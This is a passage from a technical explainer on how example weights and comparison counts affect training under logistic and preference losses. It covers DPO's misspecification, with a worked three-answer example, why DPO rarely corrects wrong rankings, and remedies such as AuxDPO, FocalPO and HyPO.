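*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) answers this for linear models with a logistic loss, when a straight boundary can separate the classes. An example's margin is the model's score in favour of the correct label. As training continues, all the margins grow, and the examples with the smallest margins supply nearly all the gradient. The boundary approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples.

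Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why weights don't affect this limit. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including three copies of it. The copies all lie at the same point, so the maximum-margin boundary doesn't move. Discarding examples can move the boundary, because the discarded examples may include the ones nearest to it.

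### A weight of 100 adds about 4.6 to the margin

The effect of a weight late in training follows from the earlier growth formula for a single DPO pair, which applies to any example under a logistic loss. With a constant gradient, the time needed to get from a margin of 0 to m is proportional to m + e^m − 1. An explicit weight w divides that time by w, so after time t, in suitable units,

m + e^m − 1 = w × t

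Once m is large, e^m dominates the left-hand side, so m ≈ ln(w × t) = ln t + ln w.

Early in training, a weight of w multiplies the margin by w. Later it only adds ln w, which is 2.3 for a weight of 10, 4.6 for 100 and 5.5 for 256.

| Training time t | Margin, weight 1 | Margin, weight 100 | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.44 | 89 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 4.57 | 10 | 4.1 |
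| 100 | 4.57 | 9.21 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 13.82 | 1.5 | 4.6 |

The result also holds when examples interact, at least for linear models. Soudry and colleagues show that, for almost all separable datasets, the smallest margins grow as ln t plus a constant, provided that the nearest examples span the data. Multiplying an example's exponential term in their equation by a weight w raises its constant by ln w. The margin keeps growing, so this fixed increase becomes a smaller and smaller part of it.

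However, this takes a very long time. Byrd and Lipton trained for 1,000 epochs, or 625,000 steps, and the natural logarithm of 625,000 is only about 13. By this rough estimate, a bonus of 5.5 would still be substantial at the end of their training. The theory therefore explains why weights make no difference in the limit, but not why their effect faded within a few hundred epochs.

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) also note that convergence to the maximum-margin boundary is extremely slow, and they study the early phase of training instead. They trained a network on four classes of handwritten digits, two common ones with 100 images each and two rare ones with 10 each. Without weights, the network distinguished the common classes from each other by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency,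 it made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

In their simplified mathematical model, if common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the rare distinctions take √R times as long to learn as the common ones, or ten times as long when R = 100. Weights based on the square root of frequency reduce this factor to at most √2, or about 1.4, whatever the imbalance. The end result is the same with or without weights.

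Their model uses a squared loss, so the effect of reweighting can fade without margins growing forever. IPO, a preference loss with a finite target, should behave similarly if the model can bring every pair to its target, because the gradient there is zero and stays zero when multiplied by 100.

### When weights keep their effect

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that linear models trained on separable data reach the same maximum-margin boundary under any bounded set of weights. Some weights get them there faster, and the fastest favour the examples closest to the boundary. If no straight boundary separates all the data, the weights permanently affect the part of the solution that depends on the inseparable examples. Xu and colleagues also expect weights to matter under early stopping or strong regularisation, because both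 keep the parameters from growing without limit.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied models that come close to fitting all their data but can't quite do it. This often happens when developers retrain only the last layer of a network. Weights still work in this case, but they have to be larger than the ratio between the classes. For a squared loss and normally distributed data, the weight that equalises the two classes' error rates is

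r + (r − 1) × δ / (2p − δ)

where p is the rare class's share of the data, r = (1 − p)/p is the ratio of common to rare examples, and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per feature, the right weight is 7, although the ratio is only 4. Once δ reaches 2p, no finite weight can equalise the errors. For a class that makes up 1% of the data, weights can therefore do so only if there are more than 50 examples per feature.

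Wang and colleagues changed the loss instead. They blame the fading on the exponential tail of the logistic loss, meaning how quickly it approaches zero at large margins. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, had already shown that losses with heavier tails need not lead to the maximum-margin boundary. The loss that Wang and colleagues tested follows a logistic curve up to a margin of 1 and then falls as 1/m. Its implicit weight is 1/m², so a single example's margin eventually grows as the cube root of w × t. A weight of 100 then multiplies the margin by about 4.6, and the factor doesn't shrink with further training. (It's a coincidence that ln 100 is nearly the same number.)

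They tested this loss on CIFAR-10 with ten cats for every dog in the training data and a balanced test set.

| Weight on dogs | Training | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, heavier tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Past a perfect fit | 60.5% | 56.4% |
| 10 | Past a perfect fit | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| 32 | Past a perfect fit | 57.4% | 63.0% |
| 10 | Stopped early | 62.5% | 63.4% |

When training continued past a perfect fit, weights helped only with the heavier-tailed loss. They appeared to hurt under cross-entropy, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to variation between runs. Stopping early brought cross-entropy to within a point of the heavier-tailed loss, so a developer who already stops early has little to gain from switching.

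A heavier tail also reduces the relative influence of rare pairs, because common pairs that the model has already learned keep more of theirs. In the earlier example with 990 common pairs and 10 rare ones stuck at a margin of 0, the rare share of the implicit weight reaches 43% under DPO when the common margins are 5, but it would be 29% under this heavier-tailed loss.

### Training for the worst-served group

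*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports the same problem with weights that change during training. Its method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the worst-group loss, the average loss on the group the model currently does worst on. After each step, it shifts weight towards groups with high losses.

In each of their three datasets, a misleading shortcut works for most examples but fails for a rare group:

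- Waterbirds is a set of composite photographs in which water birds usually appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land.
- CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, which the model sorts by hair colour. Blond men make up 1,387 of 162,770 training images.
- MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, but in 1,521 of 206,175 training examples a sentence with such a word does follow.

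The table shows accuracy on the worst-served group in the test data.

| Dataset | Training | Ordinary loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong L2 penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Stopped early | 25.0% | 88.3% |
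| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Stopped early | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard training, the models correctly classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group. The worst-group loss was therefore already close to zero, and minimising it made little difference except on Waterbirds. The models had fitted the rare training examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones, so a low training loss on rare examples does not show that a model has learned such a rule.

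When strong regularisation or early stopping prevented a perfect fit, group DRO greatly improved accuracy on the rare groups. The L2 penalties that achieved this were 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength. Stronger L2 penalties didn't help the language model, a fine-tuned BERT, but early stopping did.

In Waterbirds, early stopping without group DRO cut accuracy on the rare group from 60.0% to 6.7%. The model had learned the shortcut but had not yet fitted the exceptions. A short run keeps weights effective, but it also makes the rare group more dependent on them.

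Fixed weights were less reliable than group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues also sampled all groups equally often, and tuned the L2 penalty and stopping point for each method. Equal sampling reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, not far behind group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training, apparently because it gave the rarest group too much weight and the others too little.

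### Which regime preference training is in

Preference training often lasts a single epoch, and Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs, which suggests that models are usually far from fitting all their comparisons. Explicit weights on preference pairs should therefore still have a large effect. This is an inference from image classifiers, BERT and the mathematics of the logistic loss. Nobody seems to have repeated Byrd and Lipton's experiment with a preference loss.

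Suppose a run ends when typical pairs have reached a margin of 0.5, and the reference model gives one pair's rejected answer a log-probability 20 higher than the chosen one. With beta at 0.1, the model ranks this pair correctly only once its margin exceeds 2. According to the growth formula, this takes about 7.3 times as long as reaching 0.5. A weight of 7.3 would bring the pair to a margin of 2 by the end of the run, if its gradient stayed constant and the other pairs neither helped nor hindered it.

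Even the late bonus of ln w could matter under DPO, because the margin is beta times the change in the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. At beta 0.1, an extra margin of 4.6 means the gap widens by another 46.

Weights also affected the result of fine-tuning in recent experiments on language models, although these models were trained on example answers rather than preference pairs. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) tested a weighting scheme on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Weighting whole answers worked much better than weighting each token separately, which made it hard for the model to learn the mathematics problems it was training on.

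*PriFT* (2026) examined a method that weights each token by the probability the model being trained currently gives it. These weights changed mostly at the start of fine-tuning and created a self-reinforcing bias. In another test, which took the weights from a frozen copy of the model, fine-tuning that copy on just 2,000 examples beforehand made the weights substantially less useful.

Longer training could weaken the effect of explicit weights on preference pairs. A large model that makes many passes over a small dataset may eventually fit every pair, including the mislabelled ones, as Byrd and Lipton's networks did. But if a model cannot fit all the pairs at once, the weights still matter however long it trains.

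## A three-answer example: how common comparisons can reverse a rare one

When a model can't fit all its comparisons at once, how often each kind occurs affects what it learns. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) proved this for DPO in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. They also constructed an example with three answers in which one very common comparison makes the model rank the best answer last.

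### DPO as a count-weighted projection

A model trained with DPO gives each answer an implicit reward, β × log(π/π_ref), and a pair's margin is the difference between its two answers' implicit rewards. Since the model has a limited number of parameters, it can express only some reward functions.

Suppose that raters choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, with some set of true rewards. For a given pair of answers, let p be the true probability that the first one wins, and q the probability that follows from the model's implicit rewards. If the data reflect p exactly, the average DPO loss on this pair is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). This equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two probabilities:

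d(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. DPO therefore minimises the sum, over all pairs of answers, of

number of comparisons × d(p, q)

Gopalan and colleagues describe this as a projection. Among the reward functions the model can express, DPO finds the one closest to the true rewards, and each comparison contributes to the distance in proportion to its count.

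If the model can express the true rewards, it can bring every divergence to zero at once, so the counts don't change the solution. With limited data, the counts still affect how accurately the recorded choices reflect p. If the model can't express the true rewards, it is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the process behind the data. Fitting one comparison better then means fitting another worse, and the counts determine how much weight each comparison gets.

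### One parameter, three answers

In the example, a single prompt has three possible answers with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Answer 2 is the best and answer 3 the worst. The model has one parameter, t, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to

[e^t, e^(−t), 1]

The model starts at t = 0, where each answer has a probability of one third and the average reward is 1.0. Raising t moves probability from answer 2 to answer 1. The model can't rank both of these answers above answer 3, because answer 3's log-probability is always halfway between theirs.

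With beta at 1, which matches the paper's numbers, each comparison calls for a different value of t.

| Comparison | True reward gap | Gap in the model | Value of t that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 minus answer 2 | −1 | 2t | −0.5 |
| Answer 2 minus answer 3 | 2 | −t | −2 |
| Answer 1 minus answer 3 | 1 | t | 1 |

Comparisons between answers 1 and 3 pull t upwards, and the other two kinds pull it downwards. To find where the pulls balance, write n12, n23 and n13 for the three counts. The slope of the loss on each comparison is q − p, multiplied by how fast the gap changes with t. Setting the total to zero gives

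2 × n12 × [σ(2t) − 0.269] + n23 × [σ(t) − 0.119] + n13 × [σ(t) − 0.731] = 0

The true probability is 0.269 that answer 1 beats answer 2, 0.119 that answer 3 beats answer 2, and 0.731 that answer 1 beats answer 3. Gopalan and colleagues report the results for counts of (10, 10, 10) and (5, 5, 50). The other rows follow from the equation.

| n12 | n23 | n13 | t | Probability of the best answer | Average reward |
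|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | −0.43 | 48% | 1.17 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | −0.22 | 41% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.04 | 32% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 0.40 | 21% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 5 | 500 | 0.91 | 10% | 0.85 |

With equal counts, DPO learns to favour the best answer, answer 2. With 50 comparisons of answers 1 and 3, it makes answer 2 the least likely, and the average reward falls below that of the untrained model. None of these common comparisons involves answer 2. The model correctly learns from them that answer 1 is better than answer 3, but it can only act on this by lowering the probability of answer 2.

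The reversal begins where the solution passes through t = 0. Putting t = 0 into the equation gives

n13 = 2 × n12 + 1.65 × n23

With five comparisons of each rare kind, the threshold is 18.2, so the order is right with 18 common comparisons and wrong with 19. Above the same threshold, the first training step already moves in the wrong direction, so stopping early doesn't prevent the reversal. Adding more data in the same proportions doesn't help either, because multiplying all three counts by a million leaves the solution unchanged.

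DPO's implicit weight favours the rare comparison here, but not by enough to offset how much more frequent the common comparisons are. At t = 0.40, a pair in which answer 2 beat answer 1 has a margin of −0.8 and a weight of 0.69. A pair in which answer 1 beat answer 3 has a margin of 0.4 and a weight of 0.40. The rare pair therefore has 1.7 times the weight, and its gradient is twice as large, but there are ten common comparisons for each rare one.

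A smaller beta makes the reversal more extreme. The equation fixes β × t, so a smaller beta gives a larger t. At the common setting of β = 0.1, the counts 5, 5 and 50 give t = 4.0, and the best answer's probability is only 0.03%. Nearly all the probability has gone to answer 1, which keeps the average reward at 0.98, close to where it started, so a developer who monitored only the average would hardly notice the change.

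Changing the loss does not necessarily solve the problem. With the same counts, Gopalan and colleagues got t = 0.10 from both IPO and DPOP, a DPO variant that discourages lowering the chosen answer's probability. Both methods moved less than DPO did but still ranked the best answer last.

### Weighting the counts back to equality

Multiplying the loss on the common comparison by 0.1 turns counts of 5, 5 and 50 into effective counts of 5, 5 and 5. The solution returns to t = −0.43, and the best answer is again the most likely. Any factor below about 0.36 restores the right order. Giving only the comparison between answers 1 and 2 a weight of more than about 4.2 also restores it.

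Because this model has to compromise, the weights keep their effect however long training lasts, unlike the class weights in Byrd and Lipton's experiment.

But equal counts can lower the average reward. Suppose the same model starts at t = 2, where answer 1 already has a probability of 87%. DPO with equal counts lowers t to 1.57. The best answer's probability rises from 1.6% to 3.4%, but the worst answer's rises from 12% to 17%, and the average reward falls from 0.90 to 0.87. Weights that are sure to help would have to depend on the starting model, the reward functions it can express and the true rewards, and the developer is still trying to learn the true rewards.

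### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a different remedy, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to each answer's implicit reward during training. The offsets absorb the part of the true rewards that the model can't express. Unrestricted offsets could absorb all of the true rewards, and the model would learn nothing, so AuxDPO restricts them to differences that wouldn't affect the result of RLHF.

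Near t = 0, changing t moves probability between answers 1 and 2, so raising both answers' rewards by the same amount c doesn't change which way RLHF should move t. With this offset, the three gaps become 2t, −t + c and t + c. Setting t = −0.5 and c = 1.5 gives −1, 2 and 1. These are the true gaps, so every divergence is zero and the counts no longer matter. AuxDPO reached t = −0.50 with both equal and unequal counts, giving an average reward of 1.20.

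The restriction on the offsets relies on an approximation that is accurate when beta is large and the model stays close to its starting point, but rough at a beta of 1. RLHF with the true rewards would move this model to about t = −1 and an average reward of 1.42. AuxDPO moves it in the same direction but only half as far.

For real language models, Gopalan and colleagues trained an offset for every answer in the dataset and enforced the restriction approximately, with a penalty computed on each batch. They compared the methods on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of chosen and rejected answers, by measuring how often the model gave the chosen answer the higher probability. They trained some models on part of the benchmark and others on UltraFeedback, a large general-purpose preference dataset. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the untrained model.

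| Model | DPO, trained on RewardBench 2 | AuxDPO, same data | DPO, trained on UltraFeedback | AuxDPO, same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +56.0 | +66.7 | +14.3 | +32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +77.2 | +86.4 | +14.1 | +43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | +55.1 | +65.3 | −8.2 | +18.4 |

AuxDPO also did better on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Before training on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% correctly. After training, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in five of the ten subjects listed, including law and history, while AuxDPO raised it in all ten. But AuxDPO needed more memory. With the 8B model, it used about 82 GiB on most of the GPUs, compared with at most 29 GiB for DPO.

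These are large improvements, but they don't show that AuxDPO prevents the kind of reversal in the example, because none of the experiments on real models varied how often each kind of comparison occurred. Each answer has its own offset, so the offsets may also improve accuracy by absorbing some of the error from mislabelled pairs, even in a model that could express the true rewards.

A further experiment does point to limited capacity as part of the explanation. Gopalan and colleagues froze different parts of the models and found that AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO when very few parameters could change, such as only those in the last layer. But it also did better when all the parameters could change.

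### Does the example apply to billions of parameters?

Adding a second parameter, s, would fix the example. The model could then give the answers probabilities proportional to [e^t, e^(−t), e^s], and setting t = −0.5 and s = −1.5 would reproduce all the true gaps, however often each pair is compared. A language model has billions of parameters, so it's unclear whether it would ever face such a conflict.

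Gopalan (2025) argues that it would, in a talk titled *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* at an event run by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. A reward function has to score every possible answer to every possible prompt, and a model with 7 or 13 billion parameters can't adjust all of those scores independently. This is true, but training only involves the answers in the dataset, and a large model may be able to fit tens of thousands of pairs exactly even though it can't express every reward function.

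How independently the answers can move matters more than the number of parameters. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, arranged models' log-probabilities in large tables, with a row for each prompt and a column for each possible continuation. They found that combinations of relatively few patterns reproduced these tables well. They also generated a sensible continuation of one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated, nonsensical prompts. Answers in a real model are therefore linked, as they are in the example. But the approximation keeps improving as the number of patterns grows into the hundreds, so the links are much looser than with one parameter. The tables also describe only a model's existing outputs, and training may be able to move answers more independently than those outputs suggest.

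*D-STEER* (Raina et al., 2025) reports that a single direction dominates DPO's effect on a model's upper layers. *Low Stable-Rank Structure in LoRA-DPO Adapters on Pythia 70M–1B*, a project page and so a weaker source, reports that DPO concentrated its changes in about three or four directions at every model size tested. If changes are this concentrated, common comparisons could easily alter the model's preferences in rare ones. But the model may have been capable of broader changes that the training pairs didn't require. *MetaSteer* (2026) also cautions that the mathematics of DPO alone doesn't imply a common direction when the words being compared vary between examples.

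In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of limited capacity directly. They trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to give harmless answers, with the first half of its layers frozen. RLHF with an accurate reward model then outperformed online DPO, which collects new comparisons as the model changes. They explain why DPO needs more capacity than a reward model does. A reward model only has to score finished answers, while a DPO model has to learn at each token how good the answer is likely to turn out, and that also depends on the reference model.

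RLHF has no guaranteed advantage if its reward model can't represent the true rewards. Either method can then do better, although Shi and colleagues prove that the two methods do equally well when the reward model and the language model have the same limitations. In the three-answer example, a reward model restricted to scores of t, −t and 0 and trained on the unequal counts would also settle at t = 0.40.

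A larger model can't solve every form of the problem. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes limited capacity from preferences that no set of scores can represent. For any three answers A, B and C, the score gaps A − B, B − C and C − A must add up to zero. The gaps needed to match the preferences in the example do, so a larger model would remove the error. But when people disagree, most raters can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Matching those preferences would require three positive gaps, which can't add up to zero. DPO then can't match all three at any model size, and how often each pair is compared still influences the result.

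If a large model could eventually fit all the comparisons, the example is probably a better guide to short training runs than to long ones. Common pairs can still push a rare one the wrong way early in training, and many DPO runs end before the common pairs have lost enough weight for the rare one to recover.

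## DPO on human preference data: why wrong rankings are seldom corrected

In the three-answer example, a model with one parameter could not get every comparison right. Real language models have far more parameters, and Chen and colleagues measured how many wrong rankings these models correct during DPO. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B (an open research model) and Llama 2 7B, each with three random seeds, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, in which crowdworkers talked to an AI assistant and picked the better of two replies.

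### Fewer than one in ten

Chen and colleagues ran DPO after supervised fine-tuning and followed a random sample of 1,000 training pairs. They sorted the pairs by whether the reference model ranked them correctly and whether the model in training did. In one Pythia run, when the loss on held-out pairs was at its lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model misranked and had reversed some correct rankings. The training loss fell steadily, mostly because margins grew on pairs already in the right order.

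Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. It improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. Most of the GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached their lowest held-out loss after the first of five epochs.

The 10% figure comes from a single seed, although Chen and colleagues report the same pattern in all three models. Before any fine-tuning, Pythia 2.8B ranked 46.6% of the training pairs correctly. If the reference model was about as accurate, correcting a tenth of its errors would raise accuracy by only about five percentage points.

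### The margin at which a ranking flips

Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability c higher than the chosen one. The DPO margin is then

m = β × ( log[π(chosen) / π(rejected)] + c )

When the two answers become equally probable, the logarithm is zero and the margin m equals βc. The model therefore ranks the pair correctly only once m exceeds βc, or equivalently, once the pair's loss falls below −log σ(βc). By then the implicit weight has dropped from 0.5 to σ(−βc).

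| Reference model's error c | Margin at the flip, beta 0.1 | Weight at the flip, beta 0.1 | Weight at the flip, beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.27 |

With beta at 0.1, the weight DPO gives a pair with c = 50 becomes small well before the ranking flips. By the growth formula for a single pair with a constant gradient, correcting this pair takes 56 times as long as correcting one with c = 10. If the weight stayed at 0.5 throughout, it would take only five times as long.

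A smaller beta delays the fading. It also shrinks the whole gradient, but an optimiser such as RMSprop largely cancels this shrinkage. If the cancellation were complete, closing a gap of 50 would take about a thirteenth as long at beta 0.01 as at 0.1.

IPO can stop before it corrects a wrong ranking. In its scaled form, the training target is a margin of exactly 1, which at beta 0.1 means moving the gap by 10. A pair that starts out misranked by 50 (c = 50) is still misranked by 40 even if IPO fits it perfectly.

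### How accurate the ranking should be

Some wrong rankings would remain even after perfect DPO training. At the best solution for a single pair, the margin equals log[a / (1 − a)], where a is the share of people who prefer the chosen answer. The ranking flips only if this margin exceeds βc, where c is the reference model's log-probability gap in favour of the rejected answer. This means a must exceed σ(βc), which at β = 0.1 is 73% for c = 10 and 99.3% for c = 50. If 80% of people prefer the chosen answer and c is 50, the best solution still misranks the pair, because correcting it would take the model too far from its reference.

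Chen and colleagues used this formula to estimate an ideal ranking accuracy for four released chat models on pairs from AlpacaFarm, a dataset with four human verdicts on each pair. They did not know every model's beta, so they tried values from 0.01 to 10. The table compares the actual accuracies with the median of the ideal ones. The last two columns use each answer's log-probability divided by its length.

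| Model | Actual, whole answer | Ideal, whole answer | Actual, per token | Ideal, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gaps range from 19 to 59 points. Accuracies for whole answers are below 50% largely because raters tend to choose longer answers, and every extra token lowers an answer's probability. Dividing by length removes this effect, but the models still do little better than chance.

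GPT-2 ranked whole answers correctly in 46.0% of the test pairs from Anthropic's dataset, and Llama 2 7B Chat did so in 46.2%, though it is a much better model. Zephyr scored 46.2% before DPO and 46.5% after.

The ideal accuracies are probably too high. Chen and colleagues treated a unanimous verdict from four raters as a true preference of about 99.9%, but four raters will all choose an answer that only 80% of people prefer 41% of the time. Zephyr's lowest ideal accuracy, 90% for whole answers, is also hard to reconcile with the formula. At beta 10, even a unanimous verdict should shift the gap in log-probability between two answers by only 0.7. Zephyr's reference model ranked 41.5% of pairs correctly, so to reach 90%, nearly half of all pairs would have to be wrongly ranked but within 0.7 of a tie.

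Another part of the gap may come from testing the models on unfamiliar pairs. The training runs are better evidence that DPO leaves wrong rankings in place, because Chen and colleagues measured accuracy in those runs on the same pairs they trained on.

### Pairs that moved the wrong way

The fading weight can't explain every failure. The pair with the largest reference error among those Chen and colleagues print comes from a conversation about VPN services, in which the user says he'll check a review site. The chosen reply is a long paragraph of further advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference model favours the short reply by 457.6, but this is hardly a mistake, because a stock phrase is more probable than one particular paragraph.

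At the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss, the loss on this pair averaged 3.05 over three seeds, which corresponds to a margin of about −3 and a weight of 0.95. DPO had nearly doubled the pair's weight, but its margin had still moved in the wrong direction. The next two hard examples, about bath toys and brainwashing, also ended with losses above the starting value of 0.69.

Training on other pairs must have lowered the margins on these. Answer length may explain this, because DPO can lower the probability of both answers at once. If training cuts the log-probability of every token by 0.15, a 200-token answer loses 30 and a four-token answer loses 0.6. At beta 0.1, this alone would produce a margin of −2.9 for a pair with a 200-token chosen answer and a four-token rejected one.

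Doubtful labels probably also explain some failures. In one conversation, the user wants to put heavy things inside a piano. The chosen reply jokes about a "dumpster fire piano", and the rejected one warns that throwing large objects could injure the user. Many people would prefer the warning, as the model did. The reference model favoured it by only 0.26, so a tiny margin would have flipped the ranking, but the loss ended at 0.86, a margin of about −0.3.

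### Ranking accuracy and the quality of answers

A chat model writes its own answer instead of choosing between the two recorded ones, and the probability of any particular 200-token answer is tiny. The model can therefore misrank a pair without ever producing anything like the rejected answer, or rank the pair correctly and still produce an equally bad answer in different words.

Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They had GPT-4 compare Pythia's answers with the reference model's on 500 training prompts. Early in training, the win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. Later, the win rate fell even though ranking accuracy and the loss on test pairs were still improving. They suspect that pushing margins too far damages the general writing ability the model learned in pretraining.

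They also trained versions of Pythia with a modified loss that multiplies the reference model's term by a factor between 0 and 2. A smaller factor reduces c, which makes wrong rankings easier to correct. But ranking accuracy and win rate moved together only when the factor was 1.25 or more, so making the rankings easier to correct did not reliably improve the answers.

### FocalPO

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, took Chen and colleagues' result as a reason to stop emphasising pairs that DPO struggles with. The focal loss for object detection boosts hard examples, and FocalPO does the reverse. With p = σ(m), its loss is

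−p^γ × log p

At γ = 0 this is the ordinary DPO loss. A positive γ shrinks the loss on pairs with a low p. Liu and colleagues started with the factor (1 − p)^(−γ), which directly inverts the focal factor. It often made the gradients undefined, so they used p^γ as an approximation.

FocalPO describes the pairs that lose weight as incorrectly ranked, but p depends only on the margin, so these pairs have negative margins and are not necessarily misranked. If the reference model misranks a pair by 50 and training closes half of that gap, FocalPO treats the pair as correct even though the trained model still misranks it.

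Liu and colleagues set γ to 0.05 and trained two models on UltraFeedback prompts. They evaluated both models on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts for which a GPT-4 model compares the answers with those of an older GPT-4.

| Model and benchmark | DPO | SimPO | FocalPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 49.8% |
| The same, length-adjusted | 48.2% | 53.7% | 54.7% |
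| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Arena-Hard | 33.1% | 33.8% | 34.6% |
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 18.6% | 21.4% | 20.1% |
| The same, length-adjusted | 20.6% | 21.5% | 22.5% |
| Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | 16.4% | 17.0% | 17.1% |

FocalPO beat DPO in all six comparisons, but most of the gains are small. With 500 to 805 prompts, sampling error alone is one or two points, and only the length-adjusted gain for Llama 3 is well above that.

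Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse, using the original focal factor, (1 − p)^γ with γ = 1, to give extra weight to pairs with negative margins. The resulting model did worse than DPO, and they concluded that training should favour pairs whose margins are already positive.

### FocalPO's weight curve

Differentiating the FocalPO loss gives the implicit weight

p^γ × (1 − p) × (1 + γ × log p)

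Liu and colleagues describe this as a bell-shaped curve with the highest weights near a margin of zero, but at γ = 0.05 the formula gives the highest weight at a margin of about −2.2.

| Margin | DPO | FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | Reverse test, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.02 |
| −2.2 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 1.02 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
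| 1 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.004 |

FocalPO still gives a pair with a margin of −2.2 about one and a half times the weight of a pair with a margin of zero. The weight falls below that of a zero-margin pair only when the margin drops past about −6.9. The Mistral model was trained with a beta of 0.01, so a margin of −6.9 means that the gap between the answers has moved 690 in the wrong direction. Few pairs are likely to get that far in one epoch.

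At modest margins, FocalPO and DPO assign nearly the same weight. FocalPO's is 9% lower at a margin of −0.5 and 5% lower at 0.5. It is surprising that such a small change could raise a win rate by six points, and differences in learning-rate tuning may have contributed.

The reverse test also departed much further from DPO than FocalPO did. A pair with a margin of −1 gets 2.7 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 1 under DPO, 2.5 times under FocalPO and 5.9 times in the reverse test. The bad result therefore shows that strongly emphasizing negative margins can do harm, but not whether a mild emphasis would. Using γ = 0.05 in both directions would have been a fairer comparison.

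### Results on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Chen and colleagues' full experiment on newer models. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, where they describe the same fading weight and call it "premature satisfaction". They found that even a version of Llama 3 8B already trained with SimPO misranked about 45% of the pairs in UltraFeedback. A better reference model can therefore reduce the problem but not remove it.

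Their remedy, HyPO, changes one term of the DPO loss. When the reference model misranks a pair, HyPO treats the two answers as equally likely under that model, which sets c to zero in the margin formula. With beta at 0.1 and a true c of 50, the pair's weight starts at 0.99 and is still 0.5 when the trained model's ranking flips. Pairs that the reference model ranks correctly keep their DPO weights.

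Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and with HyPO, using the same starting checkpoint and the same settings, including a beta of 0.01. The DPO model ranked 55.9% of held-out pairs correctly and the HyPO model 60.4%. On AlpacaEval 2, HyPO's answers won 56% of direct comparisons with DPO's, and HyPO's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 28.8%, compared with 24.3% for DPO.

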